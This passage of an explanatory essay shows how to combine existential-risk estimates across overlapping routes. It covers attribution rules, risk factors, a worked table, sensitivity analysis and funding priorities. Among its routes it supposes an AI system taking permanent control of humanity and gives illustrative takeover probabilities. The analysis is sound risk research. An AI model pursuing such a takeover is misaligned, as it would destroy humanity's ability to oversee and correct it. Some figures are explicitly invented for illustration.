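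The formula fails when routes share causes. Take two routes with a 10% risk each. If they are independent, the total is 19%. But suppose both can happen only if the great powers enter an all-out arms race, which has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance. Each route still carries a 10% risk, but the total is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 15%, because both risks are concentrated in the worlds with an arms race. If the two routes are the same event under different names, the total is 10%. If the two can't both happen, it is 20%.

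However the routes are connected, the total risk can't be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of them all. These limits are often enough. If one route has a 5% risk and the rest together have 0.7%, the total lies between 5% and 5.7%, so there is little point in working out how the routes depend on each other.

Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published estimates that overlap. Seven of its members estimated the chance that each of several calamities would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They gave war 23%, a third world war 12%, AI 10% and biological weapons 2.2%. The group says that one event can count in several categories, so a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count in all four.

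Adding all the rows gives 98%, and combining them as if they were independent gives 66%. Dropping the row for a third world war, which the row for war already includes, lowers the 66% to 61%. The true total must be lower still, but nobody can calculate it from the table, because one forecaster counted AI-powered wars under AI while another was unsure whether they belonged there.

### File each catastrophe under one cause

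Suppose a nuclear-armed state believes that a rival is months away from a decisive lead in AI. It bombs the rival's data centres, the rival strikes back, and the fighting grows into a full nuclear exchange. The survivors of the nuclear winter never rebuild. This catastrophe could be counted under AI or nuclear war, and there are two reasonable rules for deciding which.

Classifying **by first cause** puts the catastrophe under the earliest cause on a list everyone has agreed on in advance. If the race for AI is on the list, this one counts as an AI catastrophe. The list is necessary because every cause has earlier causes, and the rivalry between the two states is older than the race. Each catastrophe gets exactly one heading, so the results can be added without double counting.

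If we classify the catastrophe **by what would have prevented it**, it goes under every cause whose removal would have saved humanity. An agreement to slow the AI race would have prevented this war. Much smaller arsenals would have prevented the nuclear winter, and large food reserves might have let civilisation survive it. The same loss therefore appears under AI, nuclear weapons and food security.

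Suppose wars of this kind carry a 0.1% existential risk. Under the rule of first cause, all of that risk is counted under AI and none under nuclear war. Under the rule of prevention, a disarmament agency and an AI regulator can each correctly claim that its work could remove 0.1%, but adding their claims would double-count the risk as 0.2%. The rule of first cause is better for calculating totals, and the rule of prevention is better for deciding what to fund.

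### Measure a risk factor

The rule of prevention also gives a way to measure things that rarely destroy humanity themselves. The size of a risk factor is

size = total existential risk with the factor − total existential risk without it

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses great-power war as its example. Such a war might not be an existential catastrophe, but it could push the countries involved to use weapons of mass destruction or invent worse ones.

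For illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war by 2100, and 1 in 1,000 such wars would directly cause an existential catastrophe. The direct risk from war is then 0.02%. Suppose also that the chance of an existential AI takeover is 4.5% without a war and 7% with one, because frightened governments skip safety tests. The overall chance of takeover is then 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 7% = 5%, compared with 4.5% if such a war couldn't happen. The possibility of war therefore adds half a percentage point to the risk of AI takeover, which is 25 times the direct risk from war.

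That half point is already included in the 5% for AI takeover, so a separate row for great-power war would count it twice. It is also unclear whether war would raise or lower the risk from AI. A war that destroyed chip factories might delay dangerous AI by years, and if it cut the chance of takeover to 3%, its effect on AI would lower the total risk by 0.3 points.

Ord has made a similar estimate for climate change. According to Aird's database, he guessed that removing the problem for a century would lower existential risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, compared with a direct risk of 0.1%. He reasoned partly that international tension would fall and people now working on climate change could work on other dangers.

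Measuring the effect of a risk factor requires changing it while holding everything else constant, which forecasts seldom do. In the 2026 survey, the median AI expert gave AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if progress was rapid and 2% if it was slow. Some of that fivefold difference may come from other features that forecasters imagine in a world with rapid progress, such as weaker regulation, so the difference is only a rough measure of the risk that faster progress adds.

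The sizes of risk factors can't be added to get the total risk either. If a catastrophe needs both an arms race and a large arsenal, removing either one prevents it, so each factor is as large as the whole risk and adding them would count that risk twice.

### A worked table

The table below combines the illustrative estimates of the risk from every route up to 2100. The nuclear risk that AI adds has its own row, so readers can count it under either AI or nuclear war without counting it twice. If an AI system or a dictator uses weapons to take permanent control, the loss counts as AI takeover or a seizure of power, respectively.

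| Route | Middle inputs | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, if AI had no effect | 7% × 0.2% | 1 in 570,000 | 0.014% | 0.35% |
| Extra nuclear risk from AI | 10% × 0.7%, minus the row above | none | 0.055% | 1.7% |
| Direct killing by malfunctioning autonomous weapons | – | under 1 in a million | under 1 in a million | under 1 in a million |
| Engineered pathogens, except mirror bacteria | 0.5% a year × 0.1% | 1 in 680,000 | 0.037% | 2.2% |
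| Mirror bacteria | 0.4% × 10% | 1 in a million | 0.04% | 1% |
| Other new weapons | 1.5 uses × 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 340,000 | 0.075% | 11% |
| Seizures of power | 10% × 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 6% |
| AI takeover | 15% × 33% | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 35% |
| **Total, if independent** | | **1 in 900** | **5.7%** | **48%** |

In the middle column of the second row, AI raises the chance of a full nuclear exchange from 7% to about 10%, through fear, faulty advice, preventive attacks and accidents with autonomous weapons. It also creates a 5% chance that arsenals grow a hundredfold, in which case 10% of full exchanges would be existential instead of 0.2%. Averaged over both cases, about 0.7% of full exchanges would be existential. In the high column, the chance of a full exchange is 20% and the larger arsenals are certain. In the low column, better warning systems cancel out whatever harm AI does.

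If we assign risk by first cause, AI accounts for about four-fifths of the middle estimate of nuclear risk. Almost all of that share comes from the guess about much larger arsenals.

Connections between the routes barely affect the middle total, which must lie between 5% and 5.7%. They matter much more in the high column, where the limits are 35% and 57%. That column is also less likely to be right than any one of its rows, because it assumes the high estimate for every route. But people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so someone who is too optimistic about one route may well be too optimistic about them all.

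Readers unsure which column is right can take a weighted average. Weights of 25%, 50% and 25% give about 11% for AI takeover, 2.8% for new weapons, 1.8% for seizures of power and 0.5% for nuclear war. New weapons move up to second place because their high estimate is much larger than their middle one.

### What would change the order

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

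| Input | Change | New risk for the route | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt at AI takeover | 15% to 2% | 0.7% | Takeover stays first, just ahead of seizures of power |
| Chance that the attempt is existential | 33% to 5% | 0.75% | Takeover stays first |
| Chance that a seizure of power becomes worldwide, permanent and terrible | 5% to 20% | 2% | Seizures stay second |
| Chance that a full nuclear exchange is existential | 0.7% to 10% | 1% | Nuclear war rises to second |
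| Chance that a human-caused epidemic kills most of humanity | 2% to 10% | 0.2% | Pathogens rise to third |
| Chance that using a new weapon is existential | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100 | 1.5% | New weapons rise to second |

None of these changes alone moves AI takeover out of first place, but two together can. If the chance of a serious takeover attempt is only 2% and 10% of full nuclear exchanges cause an existential catastrophe, nuclear war ranks first, at 1% against 0.7% for AI takeover. New weapons rank first if one use in 100 causes an existential catastrophe and only 5% of takeover attempts succeed. If the chance of a takeover attempt is 2% and its chance of success is 5%, the risk from AI takeover falls to 0.1%, behind seizures of power and only slightly ahead of new weapons and nuclear war.

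A sceptic can also work out what would reverse the usual ranking. If the chance of an AI takeover attempt is 15%, nuclear war is a greater existential risk than AI takeover only if fewer than 1 in 200 attempts would cause an existential catastrophe. For all the weapons together, the threshold is about 1 in 70. Someone who thinks human defences would do better than those odds imply, even against AI that plans better than people, has good reason to reject the ranking.

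It is easier to put nuclear war first by changing the outcome used for the ranking than by changing the inputs. Anyone who ranks by the chance of losing a tenth of humanity can do so without disputing the table's numbers, as the superforecasters did. Changing the period has much less effect. The risk of nuclear war is ongoing, while the risk of AI takeover falls mostly during the transition, but at the middle rate it would take about 5,500 years for the cumulative risk from nuclear war to match the risk from AI takeover.

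### From the size of a risk to a priority

The largest risk isn't always the best one to work on. An extra million dollars achieves more where people know how to reduce the danger, and where few others have already paid for the obvious measures. A rough formula is

risk removed per extra dollar = size of the risk × share removed by doubling the spending ÷ current spending

Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing AI takeover and $50 million on preventing nuclear war, and doubling either budget would remove 5% of the risk it targets. These budgets are invented. AI takeover is about 72 times as large a risk, but an extra dollar spent on preventing it removes only 3.6 times as much risk. If doubling the nuclear budget would instead remove 20% of the nuclear risk, an extra dollar would remove slightly more risk if spent on preventing nuclear war.

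The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned this way. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share in their final answers. They apparently thought that nuclear risk deserved more money overall but that AI risk was more underfunded in 2022.

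The answer can go out of date as spending changes. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after having provided about 45% of the money for it. This made the work more neglected but did not change the size of the risk.

The routes also differ in which measures money can fund. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues list measures for every stage, from reducing tension to stockpiling food and medical supplies. For AI, they list ways to prevent or interrupt a disaster, but they mark response and recovery as not applicable because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Money for AI can therefore only go towards preventing or interrupting a disaster, while money for nuclear war can also help afterwards. Mirror bacteria are a smaller risk than either, but a ban would cost so little that it could still be among the best uses of the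 next million dollars.

Work on a risk factor can reduce the risk from several routes at once. In the great-power example, halving the chance of war would remove about 0.26 percentage points of existential risk, nearly four times the middle estimate of the total existential risk from nuclear war. But nobody knows what it would cost to halve that chance, whereas the price of a grain reserve is easy to find out.
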